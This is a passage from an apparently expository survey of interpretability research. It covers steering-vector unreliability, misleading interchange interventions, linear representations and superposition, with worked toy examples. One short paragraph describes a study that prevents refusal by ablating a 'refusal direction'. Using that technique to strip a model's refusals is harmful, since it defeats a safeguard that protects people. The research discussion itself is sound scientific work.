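Steering raised m on average but lowered it for about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable, where the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour as often as towards it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports overall shares of 29% to 43%, depending on the type of training prompt.

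Tan and colleagues had found the same problem in 2024. According to Braun's summary of their results, part of it came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2-7B-Chat also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour or its dataset than on the model. Steering also had smaller effects when they added instructions that were absent during training.

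Braun found two geometric measures, both available before any steering, that predict which behaviours will be unreliable. The better predictor to understand step by step is the average cosine similarity between each Δ_i and s:

cos(Δ_i, s) = (Δ_i·s) / (|Δ_i| |s|)

The cosine between a difference and s is 1 if the difference points exactly along s and 0 if it is perpendicular. Since s is the average of the differences, the average of Δ_i·s is s·s, or |s|². If all differences had the same length L, the average cosine would therefore be |s|/L. For the most steerable behaviours, Braun's differences were typically about twice as long as s, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. For the least steerable, they were on average more than four times as long, which corresponds to less than 0.25, so most of what separates the two answers to a question cancels out in the average.

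The other measure is how well s separates the two groups of activation vectors. Braun projected the vectors onto the line through the two group means and compared the distance between the means with the spread within each group. Where the groups overlapped, steering had smaller effects and more often had the opposite of the intended effect.

Braun concludes that some behaviours are not well represented by one direction. Changing the training prompts did not help much, since seven types of prompt gave vectors that worked about equally well. Yet the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour was sometimes as low as 0.07. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore both promote a behaviour, and it is unclear which, if either, is the direction for it. But Braun used only layer 13, and Davarmanesh and colleagues found that their success rates changed greatly with the choice of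 token and layer, which offers a competing explanation.

Braun also reports in the thesis that linear classifiers separated the two answers almost perfectly, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the activations contain readable information that the model doesn't use, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activation vectors used to train the classifiers.

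Steering with a fixed vector also assumes that the same direction strengthens a concept in every context. Li, Li and Huang (2026) question this assumption in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*. If they are right for some concept, the problem also affects the sparse sum, which relies on the same assumption. But unreliable steering alone doesn't show that a concept's direction varies with context, because the later layers are non-linear and may respond differently to the same addition in different contexts even if the direction is fixed.

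### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Swapping avoids large, arbitrary values of α, but a successful swap can still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using an argument in two dimensions.

Let c be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. At some place in the network, the activation vector is x = (c, 0). Later layers ignore its first entry, so that entry is disconnected from the output even though it tracks sentiment perfectly. They would respond to the second entry, but it is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on every input. The information that the network really uses arrives by another route:

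output = c + 2x₂

A negative review with x = (−1, 0) has output −1. Swapping in values from a positive review, with x_s = (1, 0), should change the output to +1 if this place in the network carried the sentiment that the model uses.

| What the experimenter swaps | x afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| The disconnected direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The dormant direction (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
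| Their sum, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Both entries at once | (1, 0) | −1 |

In the fourth row, the projection of x on v is −1/√2 and that of x_s is 1/√2, so the swap adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1). The two reviews differ in the disconnected entry, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant entry, which affects the later layers. The output changes exactly as predicted, but through a path that the network never uses on real reviews.

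Distributed alignment search would find this direction because it optimizes only the output after the swap. For a direction at angle θ to the first axis, that output is −1 + 2 sin 2θ, which is highest at 45 degrees. Nothing in the objective favors a path that the network normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues reported such illusions in real language models, both in the recall of facts and in indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second task, they also described a convincing success with swapping, at a place in the model where earlier work on its mechanism had led them to expect the feature.

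Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would find correct. In a variation on the toy case, x is still (c, 0), but the output is now x₁ + x₂, with no other route. The direction (1, 0) is correct, since the network stores sentiment there and reads it from there. But (1, 0) is also the sum of (1, −1), which is disconnected because moving along it never changes the output, and (0, 1), which is dormant because x₂ is zero on every input. The definition therefore counts this correct direction as an illusion.

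The two toy cases can be distinguished by removing the part of v that has no effect on the output and repeating the swap. In the original example, only the dormant direction (0, 1) remains, and the swap doesn't change the output. In the variation, (1, 1)/√2 remains, and the output still changes from −1 to +1. Makelov and colleagues used a check of this kind on real models. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions reported there were artefacts of how the directions had been trained and evaluated. Even if that is true of those experiments, the original toy case shows mathematically that a perfect swap doesn't by itself prove that the model uses the direction.

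### What happens without the restriction to linear maps

Every method so far changes x along straight directions. This excludes some variables that a model might use, such as the colour of a disc in Othello. Colour is the product of s (whose turn it is) and m (whose disc it is), so no single direction holds it, but a simple non-linear map makes it possible to swap it:

φ(s, m) = (s × m, s)

For a white disc on White's turn, s is −1 and m is +1, so φ gives (−1, −1). Changing the first number to +1, for black, and inverting φ gives s = −1 and m = −1. It is still White's turn, so the disc, now black, correctly belongs to the opponent.

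Allowing such maps seems reasonable, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it makes the test empty unless something limits them. Their argument has four premises:

1. A network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm's variables. This is the idea of causal abstraction.
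2. The network may spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers may therefore transform x with a reversible map φ, swap some of the resulting numbers and transform back. In distributed alignment search φ is a rotation.
3. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and there is evidence that some concepts have non-linear representations.
4. Different inputs produce different activation vectors, and for each possible output there is some activation vector that produces it.

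They prove that, under assumptions of this kind, for any network and any algorithm there is a φ that matches the two perfectly. The intuition is that φ can act as a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies its input, so φ can translate it into the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After the swap, the inverse of φ can pick an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match therefore comes from φ, with the network contributing only a code for its inputs.

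Their experiments support this. On the Mary-and-John task, non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in untrained language models with random weights. The maps could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, deciding whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither, accuracy exceeded 80% in random networks. In the original experiments with linear maps, the first layer was easier to match than later ones, but this pattern disappeared with more flexible maps.

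These tests therefore depend heavily on the assumption of linearity. When only linear maps are allowed, a match is evidence about the network, because an arbitrary network would not pass. But if the test fails, the network may lack the variable or may store it non-linearly. Researchers therefore can't use linear swaps to establish that everything a model uses is linear, since the swaps can miss the non-linear variables that would refute the claim.

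One compromise would be to allow φ some complexity but require that it succeed on the trained network and fail on an untrained copy. The same control helped to interpret the non-linear probes in Othello. Sutter and colleagues give some reason to think this compromise could work, because the maps needed for a perfect match on the Mary-and-John task became simpler as training progressed. But they know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

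## Why directions might form, and what the angles between them show

The last step of a transformer makes some linearity unavoidable. The model stores an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary and multiplies each one by the final activation vector x. The softmax function then turns these products into probabilities:

P(y) = e^(x·u_y) / (sum of e^(x·u_k) over all tokens k)

Any two candidate tokens have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide their probabilities. Taking the logarithm leaves

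log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x·(u_queen − u_king)

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore exactly linear in x. The derivation doesn't depend on language or training, so this also holds for an untrained model and for any pair of words, such as "ant" and "Tuesday".

It does not follow that all pairs differing in gender share one direction. Here is a toy vocabulary with invented numbers, in which "roi" and "reine" are the French words for king and queen:

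| Token | Output vector | Score when x = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (1, 1) | 3 |

The difference between "queen" and "king" is (1, 0), and so is the difference between "reine" and "roi", so gender has the same direction in both languages. If "reine" were at (0, 2) instead, each pair would still have linear log-odds, but the differences would be perpendicular, with no common gender direction. The softmax allows both arrangements, so if real models tend to have the first, the cause must be the data or training.

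### How training could line up the pairs

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified model of text to study why directions might form. In this model, every next token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and each combination has its own token. The context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

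Suppose first that the model assigns the same odds to female versus male in every context that doesn't determine gender, whatever the other concepts are. Then x·(u_queen − u_king) equals x·(u_woman − u_man) in all these contexts, so the two differences must have the same component in every direction that the contexts span. This assumption holds if concepts are statistically independent, but in real text the odds that someone is a woman differ after "nurse" and after "king's general". Jiang and colleagues themselves call the condition stringent.

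Their main argument therefore relies on gradient descent and contexts that do specify gender. If the text makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero, which would require infinite log-odds. Training never reaches this target, so it keeps pushing u_queen − u_king, and the corresponding difference for every other gender pair, along the direction that separates female contexts from male ones.

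Suppose this direction is (1, 0), and two pairs start with the opposite differences (0, 1) and (0, −1). Once training has added 3 units along (1, 0), the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. After 10 units, the cosine is 0.98. Jiang and colleagues prove that it tends to 1. They also prove that the context vectors line up with the output vectors, provided all the relevant vectors start out perpendicular and equally long.

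Both proofs cover a subproblem with one concept and a simplified loss, and they describe training that continues forever. The training updates shrink exponentially as the predictions improve, so in the toy case reaching 10 units takes more than a thousand times as many small steps as reaching 3.

Jiang and colleagues simulated data from their own model of text, with three to seven concepts, and found average cosines of 0.97 or higher between output differences for the same concept. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with related word differences than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The theory shows that training can create shared directions, but not how much of the linearity in a real model comes from this mechanism.

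Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that each combination of concepts has its own token. They ask whether next-token prediction is enough to recover the concepts behind a text, and arrive at

x ≈ A·[log P(c₁ | text), log P(c₂ | text), ...] + b

Each c is a complete setting of all the concepts, and A and b are the same for every text. If two texts clearly express their concepts and differ only in one yes-or-no concept, their activation vectors differ along a direction that A determines. Adding this direction to an activation vector steers the concept, and a linear classifier can detect the concept from the vector.

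The derivation assumes that:

- the model has learned the true next-token probabilities;
- there are d + 1 tokens whose output vectors differ in d linearly independent ways;
- the text and its next token together almost determine every concept;
- switching between any of these d + 1 tokens and a reference token barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, with or without the text.

Liu and colleagues consider the conditions mild. The second is mild, but the third is in tension with their own observation that a speaker's intent or tone may not show in the text. The fourth must hold for thousands of tokens in a typical model, although words such as "king" and "queen" suggest quite different concepts.

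Their test on real models is also weak. For 27 concepts, they measured the cosine similarity between the difference vectors and the weights of linear classifiers. As predicted, the similarities were close to 1 for matching concepts and close to 0 for the rest. But they had trained the classifiers on the same pairs that supplied the differences, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions have similarities close to 0 anyway.

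### Reading a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three meanings of "linear representation". In the subspace version, the vector differences between paired words are parallel for all pairs that differ only in the concept. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes only that concept.

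The analysis covers only yes-or-no concepts that show in a single next token. Two concepts are causally separable if each can take either value regardless of the other's value, as gender and language can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

If the subspace version holds, the measurement version follows from the softmax derivation, with the shared difference as the probe's weights. Unlike a trained probe's weights, these don't pick up accidental correlations, such as French texts being disproportionately about men. A steering vector must instead have a positive dot product with the gender difference and a dot product of zero with the differences for all separable concepts. In the toy vocabulary, (1, 0) happens to work as both the probe's weights and a steering vector.

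This agreement depends on the choice of coordinates. Changing every output vector from (a, b) to (a + b, b) and every activation vector from (a, b) to (a, b − a) leaves the product of any output vector with any activation vector the same.

| Token | New output vector | Score when x = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 3 |

All scores are the same as before, and would be for any other x, so the two models make identical predictions. The gender pairs are still parallel. But the angle between the gender direction (1, 0) and the language direction, now (1, 1), has dropped from 90 degrees to 45. The vector that steers gender without affecting language is now (1, −1), 45 degrees from the vector that reads gender. With a + 10b in place of a + b, the gender and language directions would be less than 6 degrees apart.

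The training loss depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it is the same for both versions. The existence of a direction is more robust than its angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a 2024 theorem that, under specific conditions, if one model has such a linear property, so does every model with the same output probabilities.

Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for features in general. The vector used to write a feature and the vector used to read it can be almost perpendicular, and different features can have almost the same direction. Neither is possible if all these vectors must have lengths close to 1, and different features then need nearly perpendicular directions.

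To compare concepts despite the arbitrary coordinates, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular by definition:

⟨a, b⟩ = a·(Mb)

Multiplying a reading vector by M then gives the steering vector for the same concept, which connects all three versions. The estimate of M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept helps little in predicting its value on a separable one. In the second toy vocabulary, M turns (a, b) into (4a − 4b, −4a + 8b). It sends the gender difference (1, 0) to (4, −4), which is the right steering direction for gender and is perpendicular to the language difference (1, 1).

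The theory leaves d numbers free, so it does not determine a unique M. Park and colleagues chose the simplest option and say they have no principle for selecting a unique one.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capital cities and translations. For each word pair, they compared the difference between the two words' vectors with the average direction of the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with this direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did.

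The relation between a thing and its part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", failed the test. A plausible reason is that a bus has many parts and seats belong to many things, so going from one word to the other doesn't change just one property. Having only 13 pairs is not enough to explain the failure, since the relation between pronouns and possessives passed with four.

The French-to-Spanish direction, calculated from word pairs, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. The steering test used prompts that should end in "king". After "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word became "woman" instead.

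These results confirm that the word pairs share directions, but give little evidence about how the model computes with them. Adding a vector s at the last layer changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by s·(u_queen − u_king) whatever the prompt, because no later layer can respond to the change.

Causally separable concepts were mostly close to perpendicular under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, this was also true under the ordinary dot product, although the loss gives no reason to expect it. Jiang and colleagues propose that gradient descent causes this by aligning context and output vectors. But Park and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning while the causal inner product still did, so training doesn't reliably make ordinary angles meaningful.

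### Which models have the same representation?

The two toy models predict the same words but differ in their angles, so whether they have the same representation depends on how "same" is defined. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that every claim about linear representation relies on such a definition, usually an unstated one. A group here is a set of reversible transformations, and its action is the rule for how they change a vector. The hypothesis then becomes a family of claims that differ in which transformations count as mere changes of description.

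| Changes that leave the representation "the same" | Properties one can attribute to the representation |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Parallel differences, the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and shifts | The above, plus angles and cosines |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | The above, plus lengths, steering strengths and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

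The two toy models have the same representation under the first definition. In that case, "gender pairs are parallel" is a claim about the representation, while "gender is perpendicular to language" only describes the coordinates. Under the other two definitions, the models have different representations and both statements are meaningful.

The definition also affects common uses of probes and steering vectors. A probe's weights change like the output vectors in the example, while a steering vector changes like the activation vectors. Comparing the two by cosine assumes that angles are meaningful, and steering with the probe's weights assumes that lengths are meaningful too.

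Yao and colleagues find a shift of this kind in a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding a difference of means at its original length, but prevented refusal by ablation, which uses only the direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that the study's conclusion, a single refusal direction, goes further than either result establishes.

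Some changes of basis inside an attention head alter the cosines between its internal vectors but leave the whole model's behaviour intact, so those cosines are not properties of what the model computes. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they don't undermine claims about its angles. Yao and colleagues also accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model, but they ask researchers to show that the angles are stable across training runs before generalising. That seems a reasonable standard given how LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B differ.

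### How many right angles to expect by chance

Even with an agreed inner product, a right angle between two directions may show nothing about the concepts they represent, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In LLaMA-2 7B, d is 4,096, so the standard deviation is about 0.016.

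Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and report similar results from random data. In a longer version of their post, they write that the geometry occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not".

The causal inner product makes the problem worse. It is equivalent to whitening the output vectors, or rescaling them so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products. If almost all the variation were in 100 dimensions, random differences would typically have cosines of about 0.1. Whitening would spread the variation over all 4,096 dimensions and reduce the cosines to about 0.016. As Lee and colleagues note, whitening can therefore make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not causally separable. Low cosines after whitening are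 not good evidence that the causal inner product has found the right geometry.

Some of the larger cosines also have a simple explanation. Park and colleagues point out that English-to-French has a high inner product with French-to-German but not with German-to-Spanish. Suppose the vectors for English, French, German and Spanish (E, F, G and S) have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. Then F − E and G − F have a cosine of −1/2 because both contain F, and F − E and S − G have a cosine of 0. Three or four random vectors could produce this pattern.

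The same dispute applies to hierarchies of concepts. Park and colleagues' follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Their theory predicts that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

But suppose "cat", "dog", "eagle" and "trout" have perpendicular vectors of length one, and a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. Then "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1)/4, "mammal" is (1, 1, 0, 0)/2, and "mammal" minus "animal" is (1, 1, −1, −1)/4, which is perpendicular to "animal". Subtracting "animal" from a meaningless category of cats and trout also gives a vector perpendicular to "animal".

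A randomly chosen parent can fail the perpendicularity test for reasons unrelated to hierarchy, so comparing real parents with random ones is not conclusive. If a random parent r is perpendicular to "mammal", the dot product of (mammal − r) with r is −|r|², which is far from zero. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds near-perpendicular differences both in Gemma 2B and in vectors based on how often words occur together. In both cases, shuffling the parents makes the differences far from perpendicular. The geometry may therefore reflect the real hierarchy, but ordinary word statistics can produce it without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

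The objection weakens the evidence from parallel pairs much less. Random difference vectors in thousands of dimensions rarely align, so chance is unlikely to explain the alignment that Park and colleagues found for 26 of 27 concepts. Their experiments remain good evidence for shared directions at the last layer, but they do little to show that unrelated concepts are perpendicular because they are unrelated.

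### From the last layer to the middle

Jiang, Liu and Park and their colleagues all base their theories on the softmax, so their results apply only to the last layer. Park and colleagues say explicitly that they do not address intermediate activations. To see what is missing, write the final vector as the middle-layer vector m plus everything that later layers add, r(m). Ignoring the final rescaling, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

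m·(u_queen − u_king) + r(m)·(u_queen − u_king)

The first term is linear in m, but the second usually isn't, because r contains attention and the non-linear steps of the feed-forward networks, and it also depends on earlier tokens.

Yet the strongest evidence for concept directions comes from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies of sentiment and toxic language in which both probing and steering worked best in these layers and less well towards the end of the network. Probes for place and time stopped improving about halfway through.

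The theory and the evidence also concern different kinds of concept. Park and colleagues' concepts distinguish one possible next word from another, whereas many middle-layer probes detect properties of the preceding text that no single token shows, such as whether a statement is true. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that even the pair "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, since it could also stand for consecutive playing cards or for words starting with K and Q.

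Nguyen and Leng's own method works at any layer and is not restricted to single tokens. It resembles a difference of means, except that it scales the difference for each pair of contrasting prompts before adding the results. However, it assumes that the differences scatter around one direction, which a theory of the middle layers would have to explain.

Elhage and colleagues' older argument for why directions would be useful does apply to the middle layers. But it doesn't predict which concepts will have directions, or why sentiment should be easiest to read and steer halfway through the network.

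## How many directions fit in one vector

An activation vector has a few thousand entries, but a model that can write about chemistry, football and Portuguese grammar presumably represents far more features than that. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, so in superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions overlap. When the model reads one feature while others are active, these overlaps cause errors called interference.

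The errors can be small, because far more directions fit if they only have to be almost perpendicular. For any small fixed limit on the cosine between two directions, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. Superposition is therefore geometrically possible, though training may not produce it.

### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training very small networks on invented features. Each of the M features has strength zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The network must compress the M strengths into a vector x of only d numbers, using the sparse sum with vectors a1 to aM, and then recover them:

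z'i = ReLU(ai·x + bi)

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the vectors a and the biases b to minimise the average of

L = sum over i of Ii (zi − z'i)²

where Ii is the importance of feature i. The vectors can have any length, and the network drops a feature by shrinking its vector to zero.

When the network had five features to store in two dimensions, the number it stored depended on their sparsity. When all the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, that network stored only the five most important features at every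 sparsity.

An example with two equally important features in one dimension, where a1 = 1, a2 = −1 and both biases are zero, shows why. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then x = 0.8 and the network correctly outputs 0.8 and 0. Without the ReLU it would output 0.8 and −0.8. If the second feature is also active, with strength 0.5, then x = 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

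Errors therefore occur only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected loss is p²/3. If the first feature instead gets the whole dimension and the second is always guessed to be its average, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. Its loss is about a ninth of the alternative's at p = 0.1, but four times as large at p = 1. Elhage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for different levels of importance, and found that trained networks also switched abruptly from one arrangement to the other.

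The pentagon also needs the biases. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature produces a false positive reading for its neighbours, which the ReLU alone doesn't remove. A negative bias can push this reading below zero, but it also lowers the readings of active features, and longer vectors only partly make up for this. For example, vectors of length about 1.2 with a bias of about −0.45 reproduce a single feature of strength 1 correctly, but read a feature of strength 0.5 as about 0.28.

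The arrangement of the vectors also depended on which features occurred together. Where possible, the networks put features that always occurred together at right angles, so that they did not interfere. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite vectors, since their overlap did no harm.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. They are weaker evidence about transformers, because Elhage and colleagues built in the conditions that favour it: sparse features, more features than dimensions, and a loss that rewards the network for recovering each one. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear what carries over to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model. Their method of counting stored features adds up the squared lengths of the vectors a, so it also requires knowing those vectors. *Superposition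 as Lossy Compression* (2025) therefore looks for a measure that does not require a known list of features.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence that a real network adds features together. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, they gave a vision transformer one image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The vector for the image of both was approximately the sum of the other two vectors. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant for the network's vectors but not for the raw pixels. This supports the sparse sum, but it is not evidence of superposition, because a network with fewer features than dimensions could add them in the same way.

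### The noise from other features

The simplest way to read feature i is to project x on its direction. If all directions have length one, the result is

ai·x = zi + sum over j ≠ i of zj (ai·aj)

The second term is the interference. To estimate its size, suppose that d is 2,304, the model stores 73,728 features (32 per dimension), the directions are random, and every active feature has strength 1.

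The dot product of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/48 here. The contributions of different features partly cancel, so the noise from k features has a standard deviation of only √k/48. We can count a feature as present if its projection exceeds 0.5.

| Other features active | Standard deviation of the noise | Threshold in standard deviations | Expected false readings |
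|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 1.7 | about 3,300 |

With 20 features active, there is one false reading in about 300 activation vectors, but with 200 active, there are thousands in every vector. The noise also pushes about nine of the 200 active features below the threshold. Only about one in 18 of the readings above the threshold is correct. Raising the threshold to about 1.24 would reduce the false readings to one per vector, but roughly four fifths of the active features would then fall below it.

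So making ten times as many features active can turn almost perfect readings into useless ones, even if the model stores the same number of features. With 20 features active, storing ten times as many would raise the expected number of false readings only from 0.003 to 0.03.

Both assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If strengths vary, strong features dominate the noise, since one feature with strength 5 contributes as much variance as 25 features with strength 1. Training may also produce better directions than chance would, as it did in the toy models when it separated features that occur together. It may instead give related concepts overlapping directions because the overlap is useful. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps a model read both when they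 occur together. The same overlap could make the model wrongly detect "December" in a text about Christmas in July.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

The calculation assumes that the model reads a feature by projection, but the sparse sum only says how the model writes features. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions linear representation and linear accessibility each need. For linear accessibility, there must be reading vectors bi such that

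|bi·x − zi| < ε

for every feature and for every input with at most k active features. The strengths lie between −1 and 1, and ε is the largest error allowed.

If any reading method is allowed, about k·log(M/k) dimensions are enough to recover all the strengths exactly, given suitable directions. Compressed sensing does this by finding, among all the lists of strengths that would produce x, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This search isn't linear, and Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs more dimensions.

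| Type of reading | Inputs for which it must work | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | all | k·log(M/k) | |
| Linear | all | k²·log M | (k²/log k)·log(M/k) |
| Linear | most | k·log M | |

The formulas omit constant factors, which for linear reading depend on ε. Vompa's result gives the last row.

The k² factor comes from the worst case, in which all k overlaps have the same sign and each must be smaller than ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random directions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

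The lower bound shows that no choice of reading vectors can do much better. With too few dimensions, every large group of features contains a pair in which the reading vector for one picks up more than ε/k of the other. A counting argument then shows that some feature's reading vector picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k others. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with those k features active causes an error larger than ε. A similar lower bound applies if features are only on or off and the readout may include a bias and a ReLU, as in a single neuron.

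For a fixed number of active features k, the number of stored features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d. Garg and colleagues see this as theoretical support for superposition. Doubling k requires roughly four times as many dimensions for linear reading to work in every case, but only about twice as many with compressed sensing. The next layer also has a limited number of neurons, each with one reading vector, so it can't extract every stored feature separately even if all are readable.

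The practical gap between the two requirements is harder to estimate. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million features with 100 active at once. The compressed-sensing formula gives about 920 dimensions, and the lower bound for linear reading gives about 20,000. The researchers note that a typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the first but far too few for the second. But they drop the unknown constants in both calculations, so the example shows the difference in scaling without proving that linear reading fails in a transformer of this size.

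### From every input to most inputs

Requiring linear reading to work for every combination of features is very strict. Among the 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 20 that overlap most with any given feature have an average dot product with it of about 0.077. If exactly these 20 were active, their contributions would add up to about 1.5, three times the threshold. But there are about 10⁷⁹ possible sets of 20, so a set chosen without regard to the directions will almost never be this one.

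Vompa's guarantee uses this difference. It fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. If there is no other noise, all the readings have errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2M/δ)

The number of dimensions now grows with k instead of k². For k = 20, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula gives about 2,600 dimensions. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use to prove their upper bound needs about 71,700 to cover every case. That is almost one dimension per feature, so superposition would save very few dimensions. Vompa's figure is slightly higher than the 2,304 dimensions at which the earlier calculation found a failure rate below 1%, because the guarantee relies on a conservative inequality. In simulations with up to 24 active features, estimates like the one in the earlier calculation closely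 matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

This makes linear accessibility much more plausible for models with few active features. A language model doesn't need to read every possible combination of concepts correctly, since most never occur in text. But the combinations that do occur aren't random, and in a trained model the directions depend on which concepts occur together. The combinations the model misreads may be rare, or they may be common combinations of related concepts. Vompa acknowledges that the link to language models is still speculative and that we don't know how much these models use linear reading.

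### Why a straight boundary can bend

Interference can also cause errors in a linear probe that classifies its training data perfectly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain this geometrically, and an example with three features in two dimensions illustrates the explanation. The features' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), their strengths are never negative, and at most two are active at once. The probe must decide whether z1, the strength of the first feature, is above 0.5. In the three-dimensional space of strengths, this boundary is a plane.

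| Active features | Activation vector x | z1 calculated from x |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | (z1, z2) | x₁ |
| second and third | (−0.6·z3, z2 − 0.8·z3) | 0 |
| first and third | (z1 − 0.6·z3, −0.8·z3) | x₁ − 0.75·x₂ |

The boundary in activation space is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5 where x₂ is positive and the sloping line x₁ = 0.5 + 0.75·x₂ where x₂ is negative, so no single straight line matches both parts. With three dimensions and independent directions, the strengths would be linear functions of x, and the boundary would be flat.

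Suppose the first and third features never occur together in the training data. A probe that separates this data perfectly must use the vertical line. If a new text has z1 = 0.8 and z3 = 1, then x = (0.2, −0.8), and the probe wrongly classifies z1 as below 0.5. If both strengths are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probe misclassifies 58% of the new texts in which z1 is above 0.5.

Sparse coding avoids this error by solving for a small set of non-negative strengths that rebuild x. Here the solution is 0.8 times the first direction plus 1 times the third. The method requires the directions, but not information about which features usually occur together.

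Fitting three features into two dimensions is an extreme case. With 20 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the boundaries also bend, but interference is rarely large enough to obscure the difference between a strength of 0 and a strength of 1. Because of this geometry, linear probes can fail on new combinations of features, and how often they fail depends mainly on how many features are active.

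### Iterative sparse coding and learned encoders

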